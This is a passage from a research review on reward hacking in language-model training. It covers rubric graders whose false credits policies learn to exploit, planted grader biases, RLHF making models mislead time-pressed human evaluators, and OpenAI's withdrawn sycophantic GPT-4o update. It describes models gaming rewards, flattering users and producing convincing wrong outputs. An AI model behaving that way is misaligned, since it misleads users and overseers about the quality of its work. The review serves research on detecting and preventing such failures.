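| Malik and colleagues, benchmark score | Best-of-16 | 113 | 0.87 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
| Frick and colleagues, benchmark score | Human votes after DPO | 9 | 0.77 | 0.22 to 0.95 |
| Kim and colleagues, strict rule | PPO | 10 | 0.86 | 0.51 to 0.97 |
| Kim and colleagues, pairwise rule | PPO | 10 | 0.91 | 0.66 to 0.98 |
| Razin and colleagues, reward variance | Early gain in RLOO, a method similar to PPO | 6 | 0.83 | 0.07 to 0.98 |
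| Razin and colleagues, accuracy on the policy's outputs | Early gain in RLOO | 6 | −0.28 | −0.89 to 0.69 |
| Ma and colleagues, benchmark accuracy | Best-of-16 | 6 | 0.26 | −0.70 to 0.88 |

The true uncertainty is probably greater. Reward models from the same developer or base model tend to share strengths and weaknesses, so nine of them provide less information than nine unrelated ones would. Researchers who compare a dozen measurements or 16 test designs and highlight the best also tend to overstate how well it predicts.

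Only the best-of-16 result from Malik and colleagues is precise, because scoring stored answers takes little enough compute to repeat for 113 reward models. Every result that required training a policy comes from 17 reward models or fewer. Frick and colleagues stopped at nine because of the cost. With so few, a measure focused on the top-scored outputs would have to predict these results far better than overall accuracy does for the difference to be clear, and none did in these studies.

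## Training runs with rubric graders

The reward models in those comparisons differed in so many ways that it is hard to tell which of their errors mattered. A rubric, a list of weighted yes-or-no criteria, makes errors easier to trace. An AI grader decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the rubric and the grader together form the overseer. Researchers can change the rubric or the grader alone, retrain the policy and see which criteria the grader wrongly credited.

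### From criteria to a reward

In the training experiments of Zhang and colleagues, the reward is the weight of the criteria that an answer meets, divided by the total weight. Some rubrics also list faults to avoid. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula that covers both:

reward = (weight of desired features present + weight of listed faults absent) ÷ total weight.

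In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the prompt describes a girl with chills, double vision and a swollen optic disc, and asks for the likely diagnosis. GPT-4.1 wrote nine criteria worth 20 points. Two answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly named a blood clot in the veins behind the eyes, and both scored 18. GPT-4.1 then compared the two answers and revised the rubric. One of the new criteria required urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, which only the first answer recommended. Under the revised rubric, the first answer scored 25 out of 27 and the second scored 22. GRPO training with the original rubric would not have favoured either answer.

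### Rubrics refined on great answers

Zhang and colleagues used such revisions to test their theorem that errors in scoring the best outputs do the most harm. If the theorem applies, a rubric that distinguishes between two great answers should train a better policy than one that distinguishes between two good answers. The good answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the great ones from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. For some rubrics, GPT-4.1 made four rounds of revisions, each time comparing the two answers that scored highest under the current rubric. In one version, these answers came from a pool written by 16 leading models.

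The policy, Qwen3-8B-Base, was trained with GRPO on general, health and finance prompts, with GPT-4.1-mini as the grader. GPT-4.1 then compared the trained policy's answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a finished model of the same size. Each rubric's accuracy was measured by how often it agreed with GPT-4.1 about which answer in a pair was better. The pairs were either strong answers, written by Qwen3-8B, or weak answers, written by the untrained policy.

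| Answers used to refine the rubric | Win rate, general | Win rate, health | Win rate, finance | Accuracy, strong answers | Accuracy, weak answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| One good pair | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| One great pair | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Four great pairs | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% | 49.2% | 68.9% |
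| Four great pairs, varied models | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% | 47.9% | 69.8% |

The rubric refined on one great pair was more accurate on strong answers and less accurate on weak ones than the rubric refined on one good pair. Training with it produced the better policy in all three domains, which fits the theorem. Across the five rubrics, the win rate on general prompts correlates at 0.97 with accuracy on strong answers and at 0.79 with accuracy on weak ones.

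The last two rows reverse the pattern. The rubric that trained the best policy was slightly less accurate on strong answers than the runner-up (47.9% against 49.2%) and slightly more accurate on weak ones. Each accuracy figure comes from 1,000 prompts and has a margin of error of about 3 points, so this reversal could be chance. The good pair's advantage on weak answers is just as small and could also be chance.

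Zhang and colleagues counted ties as errors, so rubrics with accuracies below 50% weren't necessarily worse than guessing. Refinement may have mostly broken ties between strong answers, as in the medical example, without correcting many wrong orderings. That would still help GRPO, but it is a different benefit from keeping bad answers out of the top. Pairs of strong answers can't test for false positives, since neither answer is bad.

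GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results. Zhang and colleagues used the same model for both so that disagreements between a rubric writer and a judge would not obscure the effect of the answers used for refinement. But a higher win rate may partly reflect a closer match to GPT-4.1's grading preferences. The scores on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, are more independent. They were 0.291 after training with the good-pair rubric, 0.316 with the great-pair rubric and 0.351 with the best one.

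Training with an ordinary reward model, fitted to GPT-4.1's preferences between the policy's own answers, gave a win rate of 26.8% on health. This was higher than with the unrefined rubric and equal to the result with the rubric refined on one great pair, so using a rubric was not in itself an advantage. In longer training runs, policies trained on the unrefined or once-refined rubrics peaked early and then declined rapidly. When the rubric was refined on four varied great pairs, the decline came much later, which fits the weak form of the claim that errors on the top-scored outputs matter more as selection strengthens.

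### Grader errors during training

Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI kept the rubrics fixed and varied the grader. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers but had no influence on training.

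Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of the medical criteria and GPT-OSS-120B on 92%. GPT-4o-mini was less reliable when it credited a criterion than its overall agreement suggests. It wrongly credited 10.3% of all the criteria and wrongly denied 6.8%. By the panel's standard, the untrained policy met only about a quarter of the criteria, so roughly a third of GPT-4o-mini's credits were wrong. By the same calculation, just under a fifth of GPT-OSS-120B's credits were wrong.

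To follow these errors during training, Mahmoud and colleagues compared checkpoints of the policy 25 training steps apart. They defined

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject ÷ weight of all newly credited criteria.

A criterion is newly credited if the training grader credits it at this checkpoint but didn't at the previous one.

| Grader and subject | Agreement with panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
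|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 82.9% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 75.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

In medicine, both graders' error shares started close to the estimates from their ordinary credits. GPT-OSS-120B's share stayed there, while GPT-4o-mini's rose by 26 points. Testing the graders on the untrained policy's answers would have shown which was better, but not that GPT-4o-mini would get so much worse. Its error share also rose by about 25 points when it graded policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters during training on medicine.

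Some of the rise may come from how the rate is defined. Answers vary from one checkpoint to the next, so a grader's random mistakes keep producing new credits even if the policy has stopped changing. Once the policy runs out of real improvements, those mistakes make up a larger share of the new credits. The rate alone therefore doesn't show that the policy was learning to exploit the grader.

HealthBench scores are separate evidence that training went wrong. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the policy's HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, even as the reward from GPT-4o-mini kept rising. The policy lost about a fifth of its gain. With GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, the score peaked at 0.319 and ended at 0.316.

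In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found larger declines with newer policies. They also trained on GPT-4o-mini's grades, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the stronger judge. For an 8-billion-parameter policy, Claude's score on hard medical questions peaked at 31% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72%. On science questions, Claude's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak. Almost all of GPT-4o-mini's errors were in accepting criteria that Claude rejected. It rejected criteria that Claude accepted in at most 3.1% of all criteria.

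### The kinds of mistakes graders made

Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 53,447 cases in which the grader wrongly gave credit. In 36% of cases, the grader accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, such as one of two required points. In 35%, it credited something the answer implied but never stated. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic in place of the specific claim.

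GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of error types was almost the same for both graders and hardly changed during training. The policy was therefore not finding new kinds of errors, and an audit of ordinary answers could have shown which kinds to expect, though not how common they would become.

*MetaRubric* (2026) explains how one such error affects GRPO. If the grader accepts a generic statement in place of a required action, an answer that leaves out the action can score as high as one that includes it, or higher if it meets more of the other criteria. Training then reinforces the generic answer at least as strongly as the one that includes the action.

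The panel is only a stand-in for human experts. On separate answers graded by medical and science experts, its members scored between 79 and 81 on macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights passes and fails equally. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80, within that range, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. By this test, the two training graders are closer than their agreement with the panel suggests, and the panel may have been wrong about some of the credits it counted as GPT-OSS-120B's errors. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each training set-up only once, so they can't say how much the results vary between runs.

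### A warning signal from the policy's own probabilities

Grading every checkpoint with three leading models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a cheaper way to tell when to stop training. They put the rubric in the policy's instructions and sampled ten answers to each of 300 prompts. They then calculated the average log-probability per token of those answers under the same policy, with and without the rubric in its instructions. The self-internalization gap is the average without the rubric minus the average with it. It is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the policy comes to write the same way without the rubric as with it.

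In all four main runs, the gap correlated closely with the panel's reward (0.91 to 0.97). With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the gap stopped closing around when the panel's reward peaked, but GPT-4o-mini's own reward did not indicate this peak. In the medical runs with three policy sizes, stopping where the gap was smallest would have lost at most 0.13 percentage points of panel reward, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points for stopping where GPT-4o-mini's reward was highest.

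The signal works because the policy already meets the rubric much better when it can see it. On medical questions, the untrained policy earned a panel reward of 0.75 when shown the criteria, while training under GPT-4o-mini never raised its reward above 0.38 when the criteria were hidden. The gap can therefore show when a policy has stopped getting better at meeting the rubric, but not whether the rubric describes a good answer.

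### Planting known biases in a grader

With real graders, researchers don't know in advance which errors a policy will exploit. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a testbed in which the researchers choose the error themselves. One AI judge scores the answer against the rubric, and a second adds 0.5 to the reward if the answer contains a chosen feature. The four features were particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a set format. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with one feature at a time on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, an instruction-following dataset.

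The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs. For each of these, Wang and colleagues estimated the step at which exploitation began. They also used an odds ratio to measure how the feature related to success in the first 60 steps. A ratio of 1 means successful and unsuccessful answers contained the feature equally often, and a ratio below 1 means successful answers contained it less often.

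| Training data | Planted feature | Early odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Set format | 0.86 | 301 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

(The paper's tables disagree about which HealthBench feature took 460 steps, but its text and its detection results point to self-praise.)

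At first, answers containing self-praise tended to be worse, so training for quality discouraged it. This delayed exploitation by hundreds of steps but didn't prevent it. Self-praise was also the most damaging of the planted biases, and a developer who stopped checking after 400 steps would have missed it. Training on HealthBench without a planted bias raised the policy's score from 42.8 to 47.4, whereas training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1.

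The policy never exploited the bonus for blessings on VerInstruct or for the set format on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues suggest that these features were too rare in the policy's answers for training to find them in the time available. An overseer's false positives do no harm until the policy produces outputs that trigger them, so the damage they do depends on the policy and the length of training as well as on the overseer.

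Wang and colleagues also tested whether an AI agent could find when exploitation began by reading training logs, without seeing the planted bonus or the unbiased scores. The agent compared early and late answers and narrowed down when they changed. Its best version was off by an average of 20 steps over the six runs. Simpler monitors that judged each step separately missed three of the six.

### Accurate grading of an incomplete rubric

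A perfect grader would still train a poor policy if the rubric left out something important. To check for this, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the untrained model with the policy trained under GPT-OSS-120B on medical questions. The three panel models preferred the trained policy on 86% of prompts when they judged by the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78% when they judged without it.

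| Rating without the rubric (1 to 7) | Untrained model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely cause is the rubrics' weighting. About 90% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only about 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. After training, the policy met 42.5% of the inclusion criteria, up from 27.6%, and 49.6% of the criteria for correctness or omission, down from 51.6%. Answers nearly tripled in length. The largest gain was on safety disclaimers, which an answer can include without any knowledge of the case.

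Training with GPT-OSS-120B, a better grader than GPT-4o-mini, roughly halved the fall in overall quality in medicine and reduced it by about four fifths in science. The self-internalization gap kept closing under GPT-OSS-120B until near the end of training, so it did not signal the remaining fall.

The size of the reversal depends partly on how the researchers instructed the judges. They told the judges to pay special attention to factual errors and to rate a long list with several mistakes below a shorter answer with none. On HealthBench questions, whose rubrics give more weight to avoiding faults, the judges preferred the untrained model in only 57% of the cases with a clear winner. The researchers did not have people compare the answers.

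*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar reversal in medicine with another policy, Qwen3-4B. Training raised its ordinary HealthBench score from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on criteria the researchers kept out of training, which physicians had written to judge whether the response suited the case. The trained policy replied to the message "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for that case.

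Two AI judges that saw no rubric also preferred the untrained model in medicine, one in 66% of comparisons and the other in 94%. In writing, they almost always preferred the trained model, so rubric training doesn't make answers worse in every field. In science, one judge preferred the untrained model in 1% of comparisons and the other in 90%, so a verdict reached without a rubric can depend almost entirely on the choice of judge.

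*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* traces part of the damage to adding up points. Suppose that telling the user to call an ambulance is worth 3 points and 12 minor pieces of advice are worth 1 point each. An answer with the ambulance and five minor items scores 8 out of 15, while one with ten minor items and no ambulance scores 10. In a test on the untrained model's answers, naming one more relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

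The researchers then grouped the same criteria so that a group earned points only if the answer met every criterion in it. This recovered about a third of the loss on the physicians' criteria, while shortening the answers by 42% recovered almost none. Their full method also gives each group a condition that cancels its points, such as delaying urgent care. It raised the score from 26.0 to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1, though the untrained model also met fewer of the ordinary criteria.

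*Eat Your Precision* (2026) adds criteria that most rubrics lack, for what a part of an answer should not do. During training, a language model writes a second rubric for each answer, containing only these criteria, while the original rubric still checks what the answer must contain.

### Making rubrics harder to exploit

At each training step, the method in *Rubric Dropout* ignores a random 30% to 50% of the criteria, without changing the wording of the rest or the grader. It ignores the same criteria for all the answers to a prompt so that their scores remain comparable. A shortcut that satisfies one criterion then raises the reward only some of the time. Late in training, this raised the stronger judge's score by up to 3 points in medicine and 7 in science. The best score reached at any point in training hardly changed, so the method mainly protects developers who train for too long. Giving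 more weight to the criteria on which the policy's answers differed most did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged.

*RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2026) looks for false positives before training begins. An AI attacker writes an answer that earns full marks under the current rubric despite a serious flaw. If a separate judge confirms the flaw, another model revises the rubric to catch it, and the cycle repeats up to seven times. In a simple example, the rubric checks only that an answer names Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks. The revision adds a check on the location.

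They compared this method with four others, including that of Zhang and colleagues. For each method, they measured pairwise accuracy on nine standard test sets and used the rubrics to train three policies. GPT-4.1 then scored the policies on BiGGen-Bench, a general test of language models.

| How the rubrics were written | Pairwise accuracy | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
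| No rubric training | – | 63.2 | 68.1 | 76.5 |
| Directly from the prompt | 70.1% | 63.4 | 68.8 | 77.3 |
| Checklist (TICK) | 71.0% | 63.8 | 69.2 | 77.8 |
| Checklist (RocketEval) | 73.0% | 63.3 | 70.8 | 77.3 |
| Refined on great answers (Zhang and colleagues) | 74.0% | 64.4 | 71.6 | 78.0 |
| Attack and repair (RubricArmor) | 77.1% | 65.2 | 72.1 | 78.7 |

Searching for false positives produced the most accurate rubrics and the best policies while barely increasing the number of criteria. These gains depended on the attacker writing deliberately flawed answers. Accuracy reached only 72.8% when the attacker wrote answers that satisfied the rubric without trying to include a flaw, and 71.7% when it described possible flaws without writing an answer.

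The table is also evidence for ordinary pairwise accuracy, which gives no special weight to the top-scored answers, because the two most accurate methods trained the two best policies in every column. Removing false positives at the top improved accuracy on ordinary pairs too, so these results can't show which improvement helped training. The method also depends on AI models to invent and recognise the flaws, and any flaw the judge overlooks stays in the rubric, where the policy can find it.

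## Human overseers under selection pressure

In the rubric experiments, the graders were AI models. People may make different mistakes, and they might notice when a model starts to exploit them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, ran the first direct test of whether training makes a model's errors harder for people to catch. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

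### Training against a stand-in for hurried evaluators

They used two tasks. In one, a model built on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters read a question about a long passage, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. In the other, a coding model of the same size wrote programs for competition-style problems. Both tasks have a reliable way to check correctness. Three to five people with no time limit had determined the right answer to each question, and a program counted as correct if it passed all the tests for its problem, 34 on average.

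Having people score every output during training would have cost too much, so PPO trained the policies on substitute rewards. For the questions, these came from two reward models, one fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena and the other to people's ratings of similar arguments. For the programs, the reward was passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people usually check a program with two or three simple tests. This reward's correlation with the evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the evaluators' correlation with one another, which was 0.63.

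People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes for each answer, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes for each program. The passages average about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people about 15 minutes to read.

| Task and training reward | Change in human approval | Human error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
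|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Questions, ratings of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that people approved. It covers only questions and problems that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so the rise can't come from a change in which ones were counted. In the second row, people ended up doing worse than chance.

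An audit of the untrained policy's programs would have put the student evaluators' false positive rate at about 30%. The rate was 48% on the trained policy's programs, although the students spent slightly longer on each one and wrote slightly more tests. In one case, the untrained policy's program passed 58.1% of the official tests, and an evaluator noticed a missing condition by reading the code. The trained policy's program passed only 32.6%, but its code was tangled and hard to read, so the evaluator instead wrote three tests, all of which the program passed.

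### The comparison run with the true reward

Training might make wrong outputs more convincing regardless of the reward, for example by making all outputs more polished. To check this, Wen, Zhong and colleagues also trained policies with correctness itself as the reward and had people judge the results on 160 of the 250 questions in each task. Correctness rose, human approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate increased much less than with the substitute rewards. The extra false positives therefore came from the substitute rewards, not from reinforcement learning itself.

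The comparison is cleaner for programs than for questions. On the questions, the policy was rewarded only for its choice, so training gave it no incentive to argue well. Its explanations were often unconvincing and left people unsure, which the study counted as disapproval. Weak arguments may therefore explain some of the low false positive rate. On the programs, people became more confident and their confidence matched the truth better.

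The comparison also doesn't show why the substitute rewards were flawed. They might have copied human weaknesses or lacked information that any reasonable overseer would have.

### Missing stories and a newer model

In *Is the Evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' Valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found strong evidence of missing information. On the question-answering task, the reward models never saw the passage, and the policy saw only a short opening piece of it. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of these pieces did not contain enough to determine the answer. The policy could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound correct. In their reruns, it ended up giving the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

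They then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts. They gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model, and prompted the policy to reason first. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% along with the reward. When they removed the full passages but kept Llama 3.1, accuracy stayed close to chance and did not fall. The missing text therefore explains why the policy learned so little, but something else in the original set-up contributed to the decline.

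The original researchers replied that the limits were deliberate, because people short of time can't check a long passage either. But the evaluators in the study could at least search the passage for a quotation, while the reward models had no way to tell a real quotation from an invented one. The question-answering results are best read as a test of an extreme case, an overseer with no access to the evidence.

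Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so we don't know how often people would approve the corrected policy's remaining errors. They also did not retrain the programming policy. About a third of its problem descriptions were cut short, and a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense code that people find hard to read. Even so, the programming result is the more reliable of the two, because its reward copied a check that people use in practice. It is evidence that a policy trained to pass a superficial check can mislead people who rely on the same kind of check. We don't know how large the effect would be in a well-built training run.

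### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

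OpenAI had three chances to catch the problem before release. The model did well on the standard tests, but none of them measured flattery. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response. It finished the release on 25 April and began reversing it on 28 April.

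The user trial was a weak check because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the new reward. If people rate flattering answers too highly, that error raises the reward for flattery in training and also makes the trial look successful. The testers' doubts, which came from a different kind of judgement, were correct.

This case shows that a large developer can train on real users' approval, see approval hold up in a trial and still release a model that it soon judges to be worse. We can't tell how much of the flattery came from the ratings, because OpenAI made several changes at once, calls its explanation an early assessment, and published no comparison with a model trained without the new reward. We also don't know how often similar updates turned out well, since companies rarely explain those at length. The raters here were users judging answers to their own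 messages, and they may be more open to flattery than paid evaluators.

In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback. *RLHS* (2025) had already examined this problem in a controlled study. People shopped with the help of AI assistants, rated their satisfaction after deciding whether to buy, and later learned how the purchase had turned out. Their satisfaction with the assistant trained on immediate feedback dropped sharply once they knew the outcome. *RLHS* proposes collecting the training feedback after showing the evaluator a simulated outcome. This changes what the overseer knows but not the strength of selection.

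*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also found that a model's ratings improved while it became less honest. After RLHF, more than 80% of the model's responses received the evaluator's top rating, which a developer who counted only top ratings would have seen as a clear improvement. But all four kinds of misleading language that the study tracked became more common in its shopping scenarios.

### People helped by AI

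AI critics or debates might make people harder to mislead. To test this directly, researchers would select or train a model on the verdicts of people who have such help, then check the resulting outputs against a reliable reference. No experiment of this kind seems to have been published in 2025 or 2026. The website experiment by Zhou and colleagues came close, but a language model simulated most of its non-experts.

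Recent experiments with people measure accuracy on a fixed set of material. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports on 507 people who judged claims about little-known science and technology. In the main condition, each person chose between two statements, read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended one statement each, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single AI adviser arguing for one side, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Voting among several people, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

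The percentages imply about 92 people in the main debate condition, so the 57.6% has a margin of error of about 10 points. Debate clearly improved their answers, but their final accuracy may still have been no better than chance. In a larger group that had also read debates, people who were at least 85% confident were right 75% of the time, compared with 61.3% for the whole group. A quarter of these confident verdicts were still wrong, and a policy trained on confident approval would be rewarded for producing more outputs that people confidently misjudge.

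Help can also be less useful than it first appears. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which reports two studies of human judges, stresses that people are hard to help when they can already see the answer of an AI that is usually right. In one set of experiments in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), the AI's assistance stopped helping after the raters themselves improved.

Experiments that do apply selection pressure have used AI judges. In the mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues, accuracy peaked at 72.6% when the policy trained against the judge alone and at 74.7% when a critic argued against each solution. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training against the judge alone and training on the correct answers. Accuracy with the critic also held up as training continued, which matters more to a developer who can't tell when accuracy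 peaks.

Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026) tested selection without training. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the solutions and a weaker open model judged them. When the judge had no critic to help it on programming problems, stronger selection raised its approval but lowered accuracy. Adding a critic removed the decline in accuracy. On visual puzzles, selection raised accuracy by about 20 points even without a critic, so a weak judge isn't always a problem. The main analysis covered only 28 questions in three subjects. Choosing the most damaging critiques instead of ordinary ones made no measurable difference.

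Selecting for persuasiveness can also favour true answers. In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), an evolutionary search kept the debate strategies that won most often, and judges became more accurate as the debaters' ratings rose. But strategies labelled as deception overtook the early leaders in the last two generations, so the search was not finding only honest arguments.

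### Why accuracy on ordinary answers does not carry over

An evaluator's false positive rate is an average over different kinds of wrong answer, and selection changes the mix. Suppose half of a policy's answers are correct, and people approve 80% of those. A tenth of the wrong answers are persuasive, and people approve 90% of them. The other wrong answers are obvious errors, and people approve 10% of them. In each round, the developer retrains the policy to reproduce the answers that people approved, in the same proportions.

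The table compares unaided people with people helped by one of two critics. The first critic cuts approval of obvious errors from 10% to 1%, and the second cuts approval of persuasive errors from 90% to 70%.

| Help | False positive rate on ordinary answers | Wrong after 1 round | Wrong after 10 rounds | Wrong after 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 18% | 25% | 51% |
| Critic for obvious errors | 10% | 11% | 25% | 51% |
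| Critic for persuasive errors | 16% | 17% | 3% | 1% |

The first critic looks much better on ordinary answers, and after one round it is better. After ten rounds it has made no difference, because the obvious errors it catches would have disappeared anyway. The second critic barely improves the false positive rate, but it brings approval of persuasive errors below approval of correct answers, so those errors disappear instead of spreading. Elasky and colleagues measured whether a critic improved a weak AI judge's labels but didn't train a policy on those labels, so we can't tell from their results which of these two critics theirs resembled.

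The example keeps the kinds of error and the critic fixed, but in practice both can change. Kenton and colleagues trained the critic along with the policy. In early runs with no word limit, the critic learned to win almost every time by writing at length, which the judge favoured. With a weaker judge, it invented quotations from the solution it was criticising. A person who found an untrained critic helpful might do worse with one trained to win.

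Training against assisted people would be expensive, but a best-of-n test would not. People would rate 16 answers to each of 200 questions, which would take 160 hours at three minutes per judgement. The study by Wen, Zhong and colleagues took 150 hours. Comparing how often the top-rated answers and random answers are correct would show whether people's errors concentrate among the answers they rate highest.

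### When experts disagree about the best outputs

All these measurements need a reference that is right when the overseer is wrong. Tests can supply one for programs, but for a research proposal or an essay the reference is usually an expert's score. If experts agree less about excellent outputs than about ordinary ones, the measurements become unreliable for the top-scored outputs, which are important to measure because selection favors them.

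Some loss of agreement would follow from arithmetic alone. Suppose each expert's score is the true quality plus independent noise of constant size, and two experts' scores have a correlation of 0.80 over all outputs. Among the truly best tenth, quality varies less while the noise stays the same. How far agreement falls depends on how quality is distributed:

| Distribution of true quality | Correlation between two experts, best tenth |
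|---|---|
| Evenly spread | 0.04 |
| Normal | 0.40 |
| Exponential, with a few outstanding outputs | 0.80 |

In the normal case, an overseer that knew the true quality exactly would correlate at only 0.64 with a single expert's scores in the best tenth. Averaging about six experts per output would restore the original reliability, at six times the cost. In the evenly spread case, experts can hardly rank the best outputs, but ranking them matters little. In the exponential case, ranking them matters a lot, and experts agree on them as well as they do elsewhere.

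The noise in real experts' ratings may vary with the quality of the work. Judging excellent work may take knowledge that only some experts have, or experts may value different things, in which case averaging their ratings gives a compromise, not a more accurate score. Wen, Zhong and colleagues report a single figure for agreement between evaluators, 0.63 over all programs, which doesn't show whether evaluators agree less about the best ones. Testing this would take at least three ratings per output, one to select the top outputs and two to compare. Selecting outputs by one of the compared ratings would itself lower the agreement. The texts with several human ratings that Choi and colleagues used would allow such a test.

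*Human-AI Complementarity* also says that researchers may need new ways to collect reference scores if AI ratings become indistinguishable in quality from experts' ratings. If an AI overseer and an expert then disagreed about a top-scored output, the expert's score alone would no longer show which of them was wrong.
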